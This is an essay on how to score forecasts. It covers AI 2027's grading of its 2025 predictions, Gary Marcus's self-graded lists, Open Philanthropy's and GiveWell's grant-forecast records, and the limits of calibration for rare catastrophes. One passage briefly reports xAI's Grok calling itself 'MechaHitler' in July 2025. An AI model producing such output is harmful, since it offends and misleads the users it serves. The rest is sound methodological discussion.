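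The forecast of the speed-up seems to have been wrong mainly about the starting point. The blog Second Thoughts drew attention to its grade of 17%, and one of the authors replied there that the grade was so low mostly because they had changed their minds about the level of the speed-up, not its rate of growth. In another reply, the AI Futures Project wrote that its estimate of the speed-up in late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. A grader should report an error about the starting point separately from an error about the trend, since only an error about the trend suggests that later dates will slip.

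### Sentences without numbers

The authors also reviewed the story's text for 2025 and judged that most of its qualitative predictions were on pace. They gave themselves credit for predicting AI assistants that could order a meal but struggled to attract many users. They admitted misjudging the race between companies, since the story had put the leader three to nine months ahead and they now thought the lead was zero to two months. They also noted that a passage about companies training models to follow a written specification was an easy prediction because it was already true when they published it, and a stricter grader would leave such passages out.

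Other grades depended on interpretation. In the story, coding agents took instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. The authors didn't think this was common, but considered the "spirit" of the prediction correct because people were letting agents work more independently. They had also predicted that AI systems in normal use would no longer behave as badly as in the worst incidents of 2023 and 2024. But in July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked. Because users had only partly provoked this incident, the authors left it unclear how far it counted against the prediction.

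One reader gave a B or B-minus to the claim that companies "frequently" update their models, because the authors never defined "frequently". Another pointed out on LessWrong that nobody can grade a statement that a model is "aligned" until something goes badly wrong. That is a serious gap in a story about catastrophe. The authors could check revenue and test scores within a year, but these are weak evidence of whether people will keep control of AI.

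An outsider's LessWrong post, *Checking in on AI-2027*, had already found that essentially everything predicted for mid-2025 and due by August had happened by the end of September, about a month late. Five months of predicted progress had therefore taken about six, a pace of about 83%, noticeably faster than 65%. But the post's author called these the easiest predictions to verify, and the later grading included numbers that had fallen well short of the forecast.

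Lifland and Kokotajlo did not calculate how a simple baseline would have done, but they mentioned a survey in which forecasters expected the top SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of 2025. It reached 81%. Those forecasters also predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual combined revenue. The story's forecasts, like the survey's, were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, but they were much more accurate on revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters as a whole should not change their views much because they overshot. It also notes that people can expect fast progress on tests and still think human-level AI is far off, if they consider the tests a poor guide.

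### Why a pace is not a probability

A pace measures how far reality has moved along a predicted path, whereas a Brier or log score depends on how likely the forecaster thought the path was. Suppose two people predict 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, one giving it a 90% chance and the other 20%. If the actual result falls short, the pace is the same for both, but the squared error is 0.81 for the first and 0.04 for the second. *AI 2027* gave no probabilities for its individual claims, so the 65% pace measured against it can't show whether its authors were overconfident.

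The average can also hide errors that offset each other. If revenue grows at 1.2 times the predicted pace and research speed at 0.1 times, the average is 65%, the same as if both grew at 65% of the predicted pace. The first case is a reason to doubt the story's logic that faster research drives everything else, while the second is mainly a reason to expect later dates.

A pace is still useful for revising dates while a scenario is unfolding, provided that events roughly follow it. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe their method this way. At the adjusted pace, coding would be fully automated in mid-2028, but Kokotajlo's own median was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

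Their forecasts soon moved again. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, METR reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that if METR was right, AI was speeding up research by the amount the story had predicted for five months later. They now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

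In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to progress accelerating as it did. If so, that forecast has a squared error of 0.92 and a log penalty of 3.2. The group's old story had moved ahead of schedule in one respect, so the pace alone might suggest that the group was right, but its lead author's more recent probability did very badly. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have updated months earlier, based on what the companies were already reporting.

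Authors could make a future scenario scorable by publishing an 80% range beside each number. If the ranges are calibrated, about 12 of 15 outcomes should fall inside them. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) took a similar approach with ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, it gave one task about an 80% chance and a harder one about 20%, so a calibrated forecaster would expect AI to manage four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. The author scored the list in August with a lot of help from two AI models. The models were a convenient substitute for an outside grader, but the final count has to wait until December.

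### Gary Marcus's yearly predictions

Marcus doubts that AI will advance as fast as the authors of *AI 2027* expect, and he grades himself too. In March 2024, he made seven predictions for the year:

- seven to ten models as good as GPT-4
- no massive advance, meaning no GPT-5 or a disappointing one
- price wars
- very little lasting advantage for any company
- no robust solution to AI models making things up
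- modest lasting adoption by companies
- modest profits, split seven to ten ways

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) judged all seven of his published forecasts "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3 model, which the company had announced in December but not released.

Some of these predictions are easy to check, but Marcus himself decides what counts as "disappointing" or "modest". His prediction that seven to ten companies would share modest profits in 2024 looks doubtful, because he wrote a year later that few AI companies apart from Nvidia were making a profit.

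Marcus asked a critic to review his claim that all seven of his predictions were right. The critic wrote the opposite of each prediction and asked which version better matched the year's events. The first prediction was seven to ten models, for example, so its opposite was fewer than seven or more than ten. This is a good test for vague claims, because a prediction that matches events no better than its opposite should earn no credit.

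Marcus also made seven predictions about GPT-4 in December 2022. In his *Review of past predictions* (2025), he says they largely held for every model released in 2024, with one still pending. Applying them to later models is a harder test than he set himself, but it also lets him take credit for the same predictions several times. A scorer should grade them once, on GPT-4, and treat their extension to later models as a separate forecast.

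Marcus published his predictions for 2025 in advance and sorted them by confidence, which is a better design than grading from memory. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions as correct. That is what a calibrated forecaster would expect if "high confidence" means about 90% or 95%, but Marcus never said what it means, and he graded the predictions himself.

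Marcus's list should also be compared with a baseline, such as "this year will be much like last year", because many of its entries predict that something will not happen. One entry predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a human mind can, would not arrive in 2025. Someone who predicts this every year will be right until the year AGI arrives, so a long run of successes is weak evidence about when it will arrive. Marcus would earn more credit for predictions that beat the baseline.

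Marcus compared his view with Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a LessWrong review of forecasts by many people, rates Musk's claim "mostly false, though jagged capabilities make evaluation difficult". Marcus clearly did better than Musk, but Musk's guess was easy to beat. The same review includes a forecaster who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025. None did, so the squared difference between forecast and outcome is 0.36. This score can't be calculated for Marcus or Musk.

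### Grading Yudkowsky's past

If forecasters do not grade their own predictions, someone else may. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued that Yudkowsky had a mixed record at best and tended to make dramatic claims with too much confidence, so people should be wary of relying on his near-certainty that AI will kill everyone. Garfinkel's examples included an early prediction that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction, and one that Yudkowsky's team could build AGI before 2010.

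Many replies disputed whether the examples were a fair test. The 2010 prediction has a date and clearly failed. Garfinkel also criticised Yudkowsky's confidence that AI would improve very suddenly, but Garfinkel's critics answered that nobody yet knew whether it would. He later clarified that he meant the arguments available in the 2000s did not justify such confidence. That may be right, but it is a judgement about Yudkowsky's reasoning, not a failed forecast. Another example was Yudkowsky's use of "coherence arguments", which are about how rational agents must behave. Garfinkel said he might remove this example after two commenters offered a more favourable reading.

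The nanotechnology example led to a dispute over whether Yudkowsky's early views should count, because he held them in his late teens and early twenties. One objector compared them to a bad high-school essay. Garfinkel replied that few people that age start an organisation and devote years to a danger they expect to kill everyone within a decade. He also thought the prediction was strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current one. The early prediction seems relevant, though a fair scorer would count it as one old forecast and give more weight to later ones.

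Garfinkel also explained that he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record, and picked the examples that came to mind first. He considered presenting them as the main beliefs behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but realised that he couldn't defend this and might find more favourable examples if he kept looking. He didn't want to spend the time on a full review, so he called the examples "cherry-picked". He later thought he should have described this process in the post, and should either have defended his conclusion about deference more fully or dropped it.

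One critic objected more broadly that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who explores a new subject. People without embarrassing failures have often made no big claims. The critic also pointed out that some people publish what their own reasoning suggests, while others first adjust towards what everyone else thinks. The second group usually looks better calibrated, even if it contributes fewer ideas.

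This is a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but it doesn't justify his probabilities. Another commenter gave an example of why the probabilities matter to a funder. Work on preventing engineered pandemics can save the future in only one world in 10,000 if the chance that AI kills everyone is 99.99%, but it loses less than half its value if that chance is below 50%.

### How the three records compare

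| | Claims covered | Grader | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, for 2025 | 15 numbers and most of the text for that year | Two of the authors | A survey of forecasters, on a few measures |
| Marcus, for 2025 | All 17 "high confidence" predictions | Marcus | None, apart from the contrast with Musk |
| Yudkowsky's past views | Examples that came to mind | Garfinkel, who disagreed with him | None |

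The grading of *AI 2027* is the most informative of the three, because readers can see the claims and outcomes and recalculate the total. Garfinkel was the only outside grader, but he worked from the least complete list, and an outsider who chooses the examples can bias the result as easily as the forecaster can.

A friendly outsider can grade a forecast too generously. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the next five years "got it all right". He then lists exceptions, including a predicted wave of AI propaganda that did not materialise. American limits on chip exports and AI's success at the board game Diplomacy both came years earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted. Alexander was open about these misses, but they don't give a success rate without a count of all the predictions.

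Rivals could solve much of this by working together. Marcus and Lifland, for example, could agree on a complete list of each other's predictions for a year, grade them separately and let a third person settle any disagreements. To measure calibration they would still need probabilities, which are easier to record when making a forecast than to reconstruct later. Open Philanthropy's staff recorded theirs in their grant write-ups.

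## How Open Philanthropy scored its own grant predictions

Before Open Philanthropy makes a grant, the staff member investigating it writes an internal document with the case for the grant and any reservations. The investigator can add predictions in an optional section, which includes a suggestion to look through the document for expectations or worries that could be turned into predictions. Each prediction has its own row in a table, with a confidence level, an event and a date. Two more columns, for a score (True, False or Not Assessed) and comments, are filled in later.

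If Open Philanthropy approves the grant, staff copy the predictions into a database. An investigator who later considers renewing the grant scores the predictions while reviewing how it went. Otherwise, Open Philanthropy asks the investigator to score them after they come due. Investigators and teams each have a dashboard that groups their predictions by confidence and compares the confidence in each group with how often the predicted events happened. It also shows a 90% interval around each result, so people with few predictions can see when a poor result may just be bad luck.

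Prieto gives some real examples, including these three:

- a 20% chance that researchers would conduct at least one human challenge trial (in which they deliberately infect volunteers) of a COVID-19 vaccine candidate by 1 July 2022
- a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by 1 January 2018
- a 75% chance that an expert the staff trusted would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years

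An outsider could probably check the first two. The third depends on which expert the investigator asks. Another investigator gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant, which is partly a forecast of the investigator's own recommendation.

### The 2022 results

By 16 March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, usually three to eight per write-up.

| Status | Predictions |
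|---|---|
| Due, scored True | 382 |
| Due, scored False | 361 |
| Due, marked Not Assessed | 115 |
| Due, not yet scored | 487 |
| **All due** | **1,345** |
| Not yet due | 1,448 |
| No end date | 57 |

The 743 predictions scored True or False had a mean Brier score of 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 staff would have received by always predicting 50%. The median score was 0.160, the same as for giving 60% to something that happens. About a quarter of the predictions scored worse than a 50% forecast would have.

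Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, a set of slides for a workshop, splits the mean score into its parts:

calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

The uncertainty is almost at its maximum because 51% of the events happened. The calibration error is small. Its square root is about 0.06, so the stated probabilities were typically about six percentage points from the actual frequencies. Discrimination was only 0.037 out of a possible 0.250. Sorting the predictions into two equal piles, with 71% coming true in one and 32% in the other, would give the same discrimination, while a perfect forecaster's piles would be at 100% and 0%.

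Removing all calibration error would improve the Brier score only to 0.213, so nearly all the room for improvement is in discrimination. According to Muehlhauser, people can become well calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but they must gather evidence about each question to discriminate well. Staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto was unsure whether spending longer would be worthwhile, because investigators have many other duties.

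Staff may also have chosen questions that were hard to predict. Commenting on the version Open Philanthropy posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader suggested that people tend to ask about whatever they are most unsure of. For example, a forecaster predicting how many European countries a grantee will expand into may choose the number that feels like a toss-up. The reader sometimes rolls a die to choose the number instead. Prieto thought this might be part of the explanation. If so, the low discrimination is weaker evidence about the staff's skill than it seems, because even an excellent forecaster can't separate toss-ups very well.

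Open Philanthropy's score is hard to compare with those of other forecasters. Untrained participants in the first year of the Good Judgment Project scored 0.21, and the Metaculus community averaged 0.150 in May 2022. But both groups answered different questions from Open Philanthropy's investigators and could revise their forecasts as news arrived, while the investigators forecast only once.

The slides also report that staff did not seem to be getting more accurate over time. That is disappointing, since Muehlhauser's first reason for making forecasts was that checking them can improve later ones. One possible reason is that the dashboards gave staff feedback on calibration, which was already good, but did not directly measure discrimination. Prieto hoped to add Brier scores to the dashboards.

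### Overconfidence at the extremes

Prieto warns that staff were overconfident when they gave an event more than a 90% chance, because such events happened only slightly more than half the time. There were only eight of these predictions, so presumably five came true. To calculate intervals, Prieto first assumes that every true rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. With five successes and three failures, this gives a Beta(6, 4) distribution and a 90% interval from about 34% to 83%.

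The interval lies below 90%, which is some evidence of overconfidence. If someone's 95% forecasts were perfectly calibrated, three or more out of eight would fail only about 0.6% of the time. But this assumes the eight outcomes were independent. If one delayed project caused all three failures, they are closer to one mistake than three. Prieto also looked at ten groups of predictions, and at least one of ten groups is more likely to look bad by chance than a single group chosen in advance.

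Even if the overconfidence is real, the data give little indication of its size. The interval includes true rates of both 40% and 80%, which would call for very different corrections. Prieto advises the typical investigator to lower predictions that feel almost certain, but adds that calibration varied a lot between people and that each should look at their own record. One reader pointed out that a few overconfident people could produce the whole pattern, because well-calibrated forecasters rarely use extreme probabilities.

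In the lowest group, where staff gave probabilities of 10% or less, the average forecast was 6% and 12% of the predictions came true. Prieto says that this group, like every group except the highest, had at least 40 predictions. If it had exactly 40, about five came true when the forecasts implied two or three. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see five or more about 9% of the time, so chance could explain the difference. The events happened twice as often as staff expected, but an error of six percentage points barely affects a Brier score.

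Another reader argued that slight overconfidence in several of the outer groups was decent evidence of a general problem, even if each error could be due to chance. Prieto responded with three checks. He pooled the predictions into two groups, above and below 50%, and found errors toward overconfidence, but the intervals still included perfect calibration. He also calculated a measure used by Metaculus, on which scores between 0 and 1 indicate overconfidence, and got 0.175. Finally, he fitted a line to the ten groups and got a slope between 0.77 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect calibration and lower values mean overconfidence.

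Prieto considered the slope the strongest of the three, but the method he names, ordinary least squares, gives each group the same weight, so the eight predictions above 90% count as much as a group many times larger. A reader suggested fitting the line to all 743 predictions separately, which would avoid this. Mild overconfidence is likely on the existing evidence, but an exact figure for it would be unreliable.

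General optimism about grantees doesn't explain the pattern well. Only 2% of the predictions were about bad outcomes, so nearly all of the low probabilities were also about good outcomes. Staff were too optimistic about the successes they thought almost certain and, unless the result for the low-probability predictions was due to chance, too pessimistic about those they thought unlikely.

### Missing scores and distant dates

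Of the 1,345 predictions that had come due, 602 (45%) had no True or False score. Most were overdue because staff were waiting to score them until they considered renewing the grant. Others were too much work to check. Prieto acknowledges that these predictions may differ from the scored ones in unpredictable ways. For example, grants that might be renewed could be going unusually well, and vague predictions are more likely to be marked Not Assessed.

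The missing scores would have to be quite bad to erase the staff's advantage over always saying 50%. For all 1,345 predictions to average 0.25, the missing 602 would need to average

(1,345 × 0.25 − 743 × 0.217) / 602 ≈ 0.29

That is possible but would be a surprisingly bad result. If the missing scores averaged 0.25 instead, the overall score would be 0.232. The missing scores matter more for the finer-grained results, because a dozen more predictions above 90% could reverse what the first eight seemed to show.

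Predictions about distant dates were about as accurate as those about near ones. This is only mildly encouraging for long-range forecasters, because about half of the predictions were for dates no more than two years away, and only 13% were for dates four or more years away. Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts in 2016, so a five-year forecast could have come due by March 2022 only if staff had made it in the first year or so.

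Prieto suspects that investigators avoided the hardest long-range questions. He cites PredictionBook, a site where users choose what to predict and do better on longer forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project, where the organisers chose the questions, accuracy fell as the time until the answer increased. A later date may also not make a question harder. For example, if researchers will publish their findings whenever they finish, a two-year delay doesn't necessarily make the findings harder to predict. The result therefore shows that staff could choose distant questions they were able to answer moderately well, but not that they could answer whatever distant question a funder most needed to ask.

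### The forecaster as judge

The most serious weakness is that the same person usually makes a prediction, scores it and is the main contact for the grantee whose work will decide the outcome. Prieto admits that investigators may choose events that are easy to predict or give themselves the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases, perhaps without realising it. In the slides, he says he is "very scared of Goodhart's Law", the tendency for a measure to become unreliable once people aim for it.

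Slightly generous marking would be enough to explain the staff's advantage. Staff beat a score of 0.25 by 0.033 on average, or about 24.5 points over 743 predictions. Suppose an investigator gave an event a 70% chance and marked it True when a stricter judge would have marked it False. That would cut the squared gap from 0.49 to 0.09, a gain of 0.40. About 61 such marks, 8% of the total, would account for the whole advantage. There is no evidence that staff did this, but nobody has published a check that would rule it out.

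Investigators might also distort the forecasts themselves. One reader suggested that an investigator who wants colleagues to approve a grant could put its chance of success at 90% to sound confident. This would hurt the investigator's score, but only after the grantee had received the money.

A random outside audit could measure generous scoring. An auditor would:

1. Draw 100 predictions at random from the 743 scored ones, and another 50 from the 602 without a score.
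2. Read the grant files with the original probabilities and scores hidden.
3. Score each prediction, asking the investigator for facts where the files are not enough.
4. Publish how often the auditor and investigator disagreed, and in whose favour.

If the auditor overturned none of the 100 scores, the true error rate would probably be under 3%, and the published result would stand. If the auditor overturned eight, the true error rate would probably be between about 5% and 14%, and the staff's advantage over always saying 50% would be in doubt if most of the errors were in their favour. Checking the 50 unscored predictions would show whether the missing results were unusually bad.

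If each prediction took the auditor an hour and the investigator half an hour, the audit would take 225 hours, a little under six weeks of full-time work. Staff made roughly one prediction per million dollars granted, so this is a small amount of work for a funder of that size. Prieto mostly raises other objections. Much of the information is confidential, outsiders would lack the background to understand many of the predictions, and an auditor who pestered grantees could damage their relationship with the funder. A confidentiality agreement and a rule against contacting grantees would reduce these problems, though the auditor would then depend partly on the investigator's account.

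An audit of scores would not stop investigators from choosing easy or unimportant questions. One reader proposed having a colleague read the write-up and request predictions on whatever mattered most to the decision. Open Philanthropy was already trying something similar in 2022, but Prieto thought it would be hard to expand because the colleague would need a lot of background and investigators had little time to provide it. The forum essay *potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm* proposes forecasting what evaluators will say about a project several years after it is funded. This would separate the forecaster from the judge, and everyone would know from the start that the project would be evaluated.

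### What the predictions were about

Most of the published examples concern hiring, project milestones, expert opinions or renewal. They can show whether investigators understand the organisations they fund, but not whether a grant made a catastrophe less likely. A biosecurity group could hire everyone it planned to and publish every report on time without reducing the risk of a pandemic.

Muehlhauser accepted this limitation from the start. He argued that when a funder can't measure its impact, it can at least check whether the events it predicted happened as often as it expected. Prieto calls this a "silver standard" for accountability. It is better than no feedback, especially if an investigator would otherwise forget what a grantee had promised. But a funder could have an excellent Brier score while supporting projects that achieve nothing, because a prediction about a new communications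 officer counts as much as one about a vaccine trial.

The scores do not show what would have happened without the grant. Suppose an investigator gives a country an 80% chance of adopting laboratory safety rules if a campaign group gets a grant and a 70% chance if it does not, a difference of only ten percentage points. If the country adopts the rules, the 80% forecast has a squared error of 0.04, the same as if the chance without the grant had been zero.

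Wu and Dworkin (2023), in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, describe a pilot by the Federation of American Scientists that tries to include importance. Reviewers of research proposals forecast the probability of each outcome and rate its scientific and social impact from 1 to 10, with each extra point representing a doubling. After the projects end, a panel of experts judges the impact. For a funder that wants to know what difference its money makes, they give the formula

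"but for" impact = expected value with funding − expected value without it

Only one of those two values can be compared with events, since the funder either makes the grant or does not. In their pilot, Wu and Dworkin assumed that the value without funding was about zero, because universities and companies rarely pursue such projects. Open Philanthropy could not simply make the same assumption, because many of its grantees have other donors. The panel is the more useful idea for a funder of catastrophic-risk work. The panel could judge whether a project changed a policy or produced a tool that others use, though its view of how much this reduced the risk would still be an opinion.

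Wu and Dworkin knew of no other grantmaker that had publicised its internal forecasts about grants. They noted that Open Philanthropy's forecasts did not directly influence its funding decisions, and Prieto reports that some staff therefore saw little value in making them. He suggests that investigators might do better to spend less time on individual grants and more on broad questions of strategy.

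### GiveWell's forecasts

GiveWell, which recommends grants mainly for health programmes in poor countries, later published a similar review, *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024). It covers 660 forecasts that GiveWell's researchers made between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had outcomes. Events that the researchers thought unlikely happened somewhat more often than they expected, and likely ones somewhat less often. In the 10–20% group, for example, the average forecast was 17%, but 25% of the events happened. This is mild overconfidence, which Open Philanthropy's forecasters also seem to have shown.

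GiveWell called its score reasonable but did not publish a Brier score, so its discrimination can't be compared with Open Philanthropy's. Only 30% of the review's forecasts had resolved, so it may also over-represent quick and simple questions.

GiveWell considered the lessons about writing useful forecasts more important than its score. When it funded chlorine dispensers for drinking water in January 2022, it gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 its best estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness would be at least six to eight times that of giving people cash. By April 2023, GiveWell had too little new data to update the estimate, so it could not score the forecast on time. It found that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about how soon work would be finished.

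That forecast is closer to GiveWell's purpose than a prediction about hiring, because GiveWell chooses grants largely by how much good it thinks they do per dollar. It is still a forecast of GiveWell's own calculation, though new data on how many people drink treated water could change that calculation in a way that staff opinion alone could not. Open Philanthropy's staff have no comparable measurement for the probability of human extinction.

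GiveWell also makes its forecasts easier for outsiders to examine by publishing them on its grant pages. In 2024 it posted a selection on Metaculus, where the public could make their own predictions and compete for $2,250 in prizes for helpful comments. Comparing the public's forecasts with GiveWell's would show whether its researchers predict more accurately than outsiders. Open Philanthropy couldn't make this comparison because each of its questions had only one forecast. GiveWell planned to repeat the analysis every year and to review the performance of past grants separately.

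### After the 2022 report

In February 2024, Open Philanthropy made forecasting an official area for grants. Tereick (2024) explains in *New Grantmaking Program* that the new team of two would also run the organisation's internal forecasting and "occasionally publish insights" like Prieto's report. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a second report on the accuracy of its grant predictions since then.

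Of the 2,850 predictions, 1,448 were not yet due in March 2022. Only about 370 of the 2,850 looked four or more years ahead, so roughly 1,000 or more of those 1,448 must have come due since. Scoring them could more than double the sample and show whether the overconfidence in predictions above 90% was real.

On 25 February 2026, Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, which closed on 30 March. The announcement appears in its *Request for Proposals* for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, through which it had planned to spend $8–10 million. It still intended to evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer of them. Coefficient Giving says it will continue to make key forecasting grants through other funds, such as the one for AI, and that its grantmakers still often predict the outcomes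 of grants to test and refine their judgement.

Coefficient Giving gave no reason in either notice for closing the fund. The fund paid for other people's forecasting, so its closure does not show that the internal predictions had failed or that anyone had lost interest in them. But the forecasting team had also managed the process investigators used to make and score those predictions, and Coefficient Giving does not say on the fund's page who manages it now.

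Abramovitch (2026), formerly the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, argues in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that funders in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting with no tangible results. He contrasts this with grants that got hens out of cages or prevented deaths from malaria. He thinks forecasting keeps attracting money partly because people in the movement enjoy it.

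According to Abramovitch, the Forecasting Research Institute has received tens of millions of dollars. Its head replied that its forecasts had influenced AI companies' safety policies and informed US national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. He gave one partly checkable example. Participants in the institute's 2022 tournament had predicted that most existing tests would soon be too easy for AI, and he says this helped persuade Open Philanthropy to fund better ones. Another organisation, the Swift Centre, denied Abramovitch's claim that it had received millions in funding, and he agreed to correct it.

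Abramovitch is right that a funder should expect visible benefits after spending so much, and his own forecasting success makes it harder to claim that he doesn't understand the subject. But he judges the field as a whole, without comparing individual grants with what investigators expected when they made them. The institute has an obvious interest in defending its work, and outsiders can't credit it with successes it can't describe. An independent evaluator with access to confidential files could examine both claims. Abramovitch also predicted that Coefficient Giving will still make at least $5 million of forecasting grants a year in 2026 and 2027, which outsiders can check more easily. A commenter put the fund's grants in 2025 at $15.9 million.

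Coefficient Giving's account of its successes shows why its catastrophic-risk grants are harder to score than its others. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that its global health grants have saved more than 100,000 lives. For AI safety, he says that Coefficient Giving jump-started the field and that a training programme grew from five fellows to several groups a year, each of around 100. The programme reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. Investigators can predict and check outcomes like these, but Berger does not estimate how much they have reduced the risk from AI.

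Berger also assesses his own expectations about AI. He began each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow down, and was struck that people who expected human-level AI soon had been much more accurate. He gives no probabilities for his expectations, so no one can calculate how wrong he was. Coefficient Giving's leaders have recently paid more attention to the possibility that human-level AI will arrive soon, and this question could affect far more money than a prediction about whether a grantee will hire two researchers on time.

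## Why a good record on frequent questions does not validate estimates of rare catastrophes

Suppose an investigator at a foundation has forecast hundreds of grant outcomes and world events, with an excellent Brier score. She also puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%. A colleague deciding whether to believe the 1% might reason as follows:

1. She is calibrated on many questions.
2. Calibration is a general skill.
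3. So her 1% deserves trust.

Calibration over many questions is an average, so it can hide a large error in the few forecasts that most resemble the one in dispute. Suppose a forecaster gave ten of 500 events a 1% chance, and one of those ten happened. That is ten times as often as she expected, but by Murphy's formula it adds only 10 × (0.01 − 0.10)² / 500, or 0.00016, to her Brier score, which is too little for anyone to notice.

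### Telling 1% from 0.1%

A rival might put the chance of extinction at 0.1% where she puts it at 1%. On any question where they give these forecasts and the event does not happen, her squared gap is 0.0001 and his is 0.000001, a difference of about 0.0001. If she had said 71% instead of 70% about a single bill that then passed, her squared gap would have improved by 0.0059, about 60 times as much. Luck on ordinary questions therefore affects their scores far more than the difference between their extinction forecasts.

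The log score does better because it depends on the ratio between two probabilities. Suppose the two forecasters answer a long series of independent questions, she always says 1%, he always says 0.1%, and one of them is right. Each outcome shifts the odds between them:

- if the event happens, by a factor of 0.01 / 0.001 = 10 in her favour
- if it does not, by a factor of 0.999 / 0.99 ≈ 1.009 in his favour

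Taking natural logarithms turns these factors into amounts that can be added up, 2.303 for her and 0.00905 for him. Evidence of 20 to 1 is then ln(20), or 2.996. If 1% is right, the average evidence per question in her favour is

0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 ≈ 0.0141

and 2.996 / 0.0141 is about 210 questions. If 0.1% is right, the average evidence in his favour is

0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.303 ≈ 0.0067

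and it takes about 445 questions. He needs more because his evidence comes in tiny amounts, from things not happening, and a single event wipes out the gains from about 250 quiet questions.

These are averages, so a particular series of events can mislead. Even if the 1% estimate is right, there is a 12% chance that none of the first 210 events will happen. The evidence would then favour the wrong forecaster by nearly 7 to 1.

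Hardly anyone has a record with hundreds of forecasts as low as 1%. The tournaments that made superforecasters famous deliberately avoided such questions. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the organisers wanted questions of middling difficulty, so they chose events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance. Asking whether more than 100 million people would die in a nuclear war the next day would have been pointless, since virtually everyone would get it right. If only 25 of a forecaster's 500 questions are at the 1% level and none of those events happens, the result favours a true probability of 0.1% over 1% by only 5 to 4.

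Large numbers of forecasts can make the data look more informative than they are. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015) analysed 764,448 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, on only 288 questions. If 2,000 people each give the same event a 1% chance, there is still only one outcome to score them against. Raising forecasts of 0% to avoid infinite values also discards information about rare events. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), a study of 44 superforecasters and 123 events, changed every forecast of 0% to 0.1%, so its results can't distinguish a forecaster who says one in a thousand from one who rules the event out.

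The questions must also be independent. Fifty questions about whether each of 50 countries will have 10,000 deaths from a new disease look like 50 tests, but one pandemic could decide them all. If questions come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, 445 questions are worth only about 81, and the forecasters would need about 2,450 to get the same evidence.

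### What changes when the event is rare

Even if someone collected enough questions to show that the investigator's small probabilities are accurate, her skill might not extend to forecasting extinction. Predicting whether a government will fall this year mostly requires following the news closely and knowing how often governments fall. An estimate of the risk from engineered pathogens depends on what a small group could do in a laboratory, and an estimate of the risk from AI depends on whether people can control systems that nobody has built yet. Skill varies between subjects even on ordinary questions. In the 25-year forecasts that came due in 2022, specialists in nuclear proliferation beat generalists on their own subject, but specialists in borders and secessions did not.

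Forecasters usually start from a base rate, but for many catastrophes they have no agreed one. Natural epidemics that killed more than 1% of humanity are rare, but historians can count them. Someone estimating the risk of extinction from AI could start from the extinction of other species, past technological revolutions or industrial accidents, and these starting points lead to very different numbers. A good forecaster adjusts sensibly from any starting point, but her record on elections doesn't show that she chose the right one for a catastrophe.

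It is unclear whether her likely errors make her 1% estimate too high or too low. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites several studies in which people overestimated rare events and avoided probabilities near 0 and 1, which suggests that her estimate is too high. But the probabilities Open Philanthropy's staff gave in their lowest band were too low, though chance could explain that result.

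The same forecasting skill is also less useful when events are rare. Tetlock and colleagues give hypothetical curves, based on earlier tournament data, for how well people distinguish events that happen from events that don't. On these curves, a superforecaster who raises the alarm before 84% of the events that happen also raises it for 50% of those that don't. An ordinary forecaster who catches the same 84% raises it for 67% of those that don't. If half of all the events happen, the chance that an event will happen is 63% after a superforecaster's alarm and 56% after an ordinary forecaster's. If only 1% happen, the chances are 1.7% and 1.3%. The superforecaster is still better, but a government would probably respond to both alarms in the same way.

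Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of selecting and training forecasters to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They say that nobody knows at what point the benefit disappears, and that no one has tested whether the resulting teams can cope with extreme risks. This concession is important because these researchers have the most to gain from claiming that forecasting skill is general.

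### Scores that exist only if people survive

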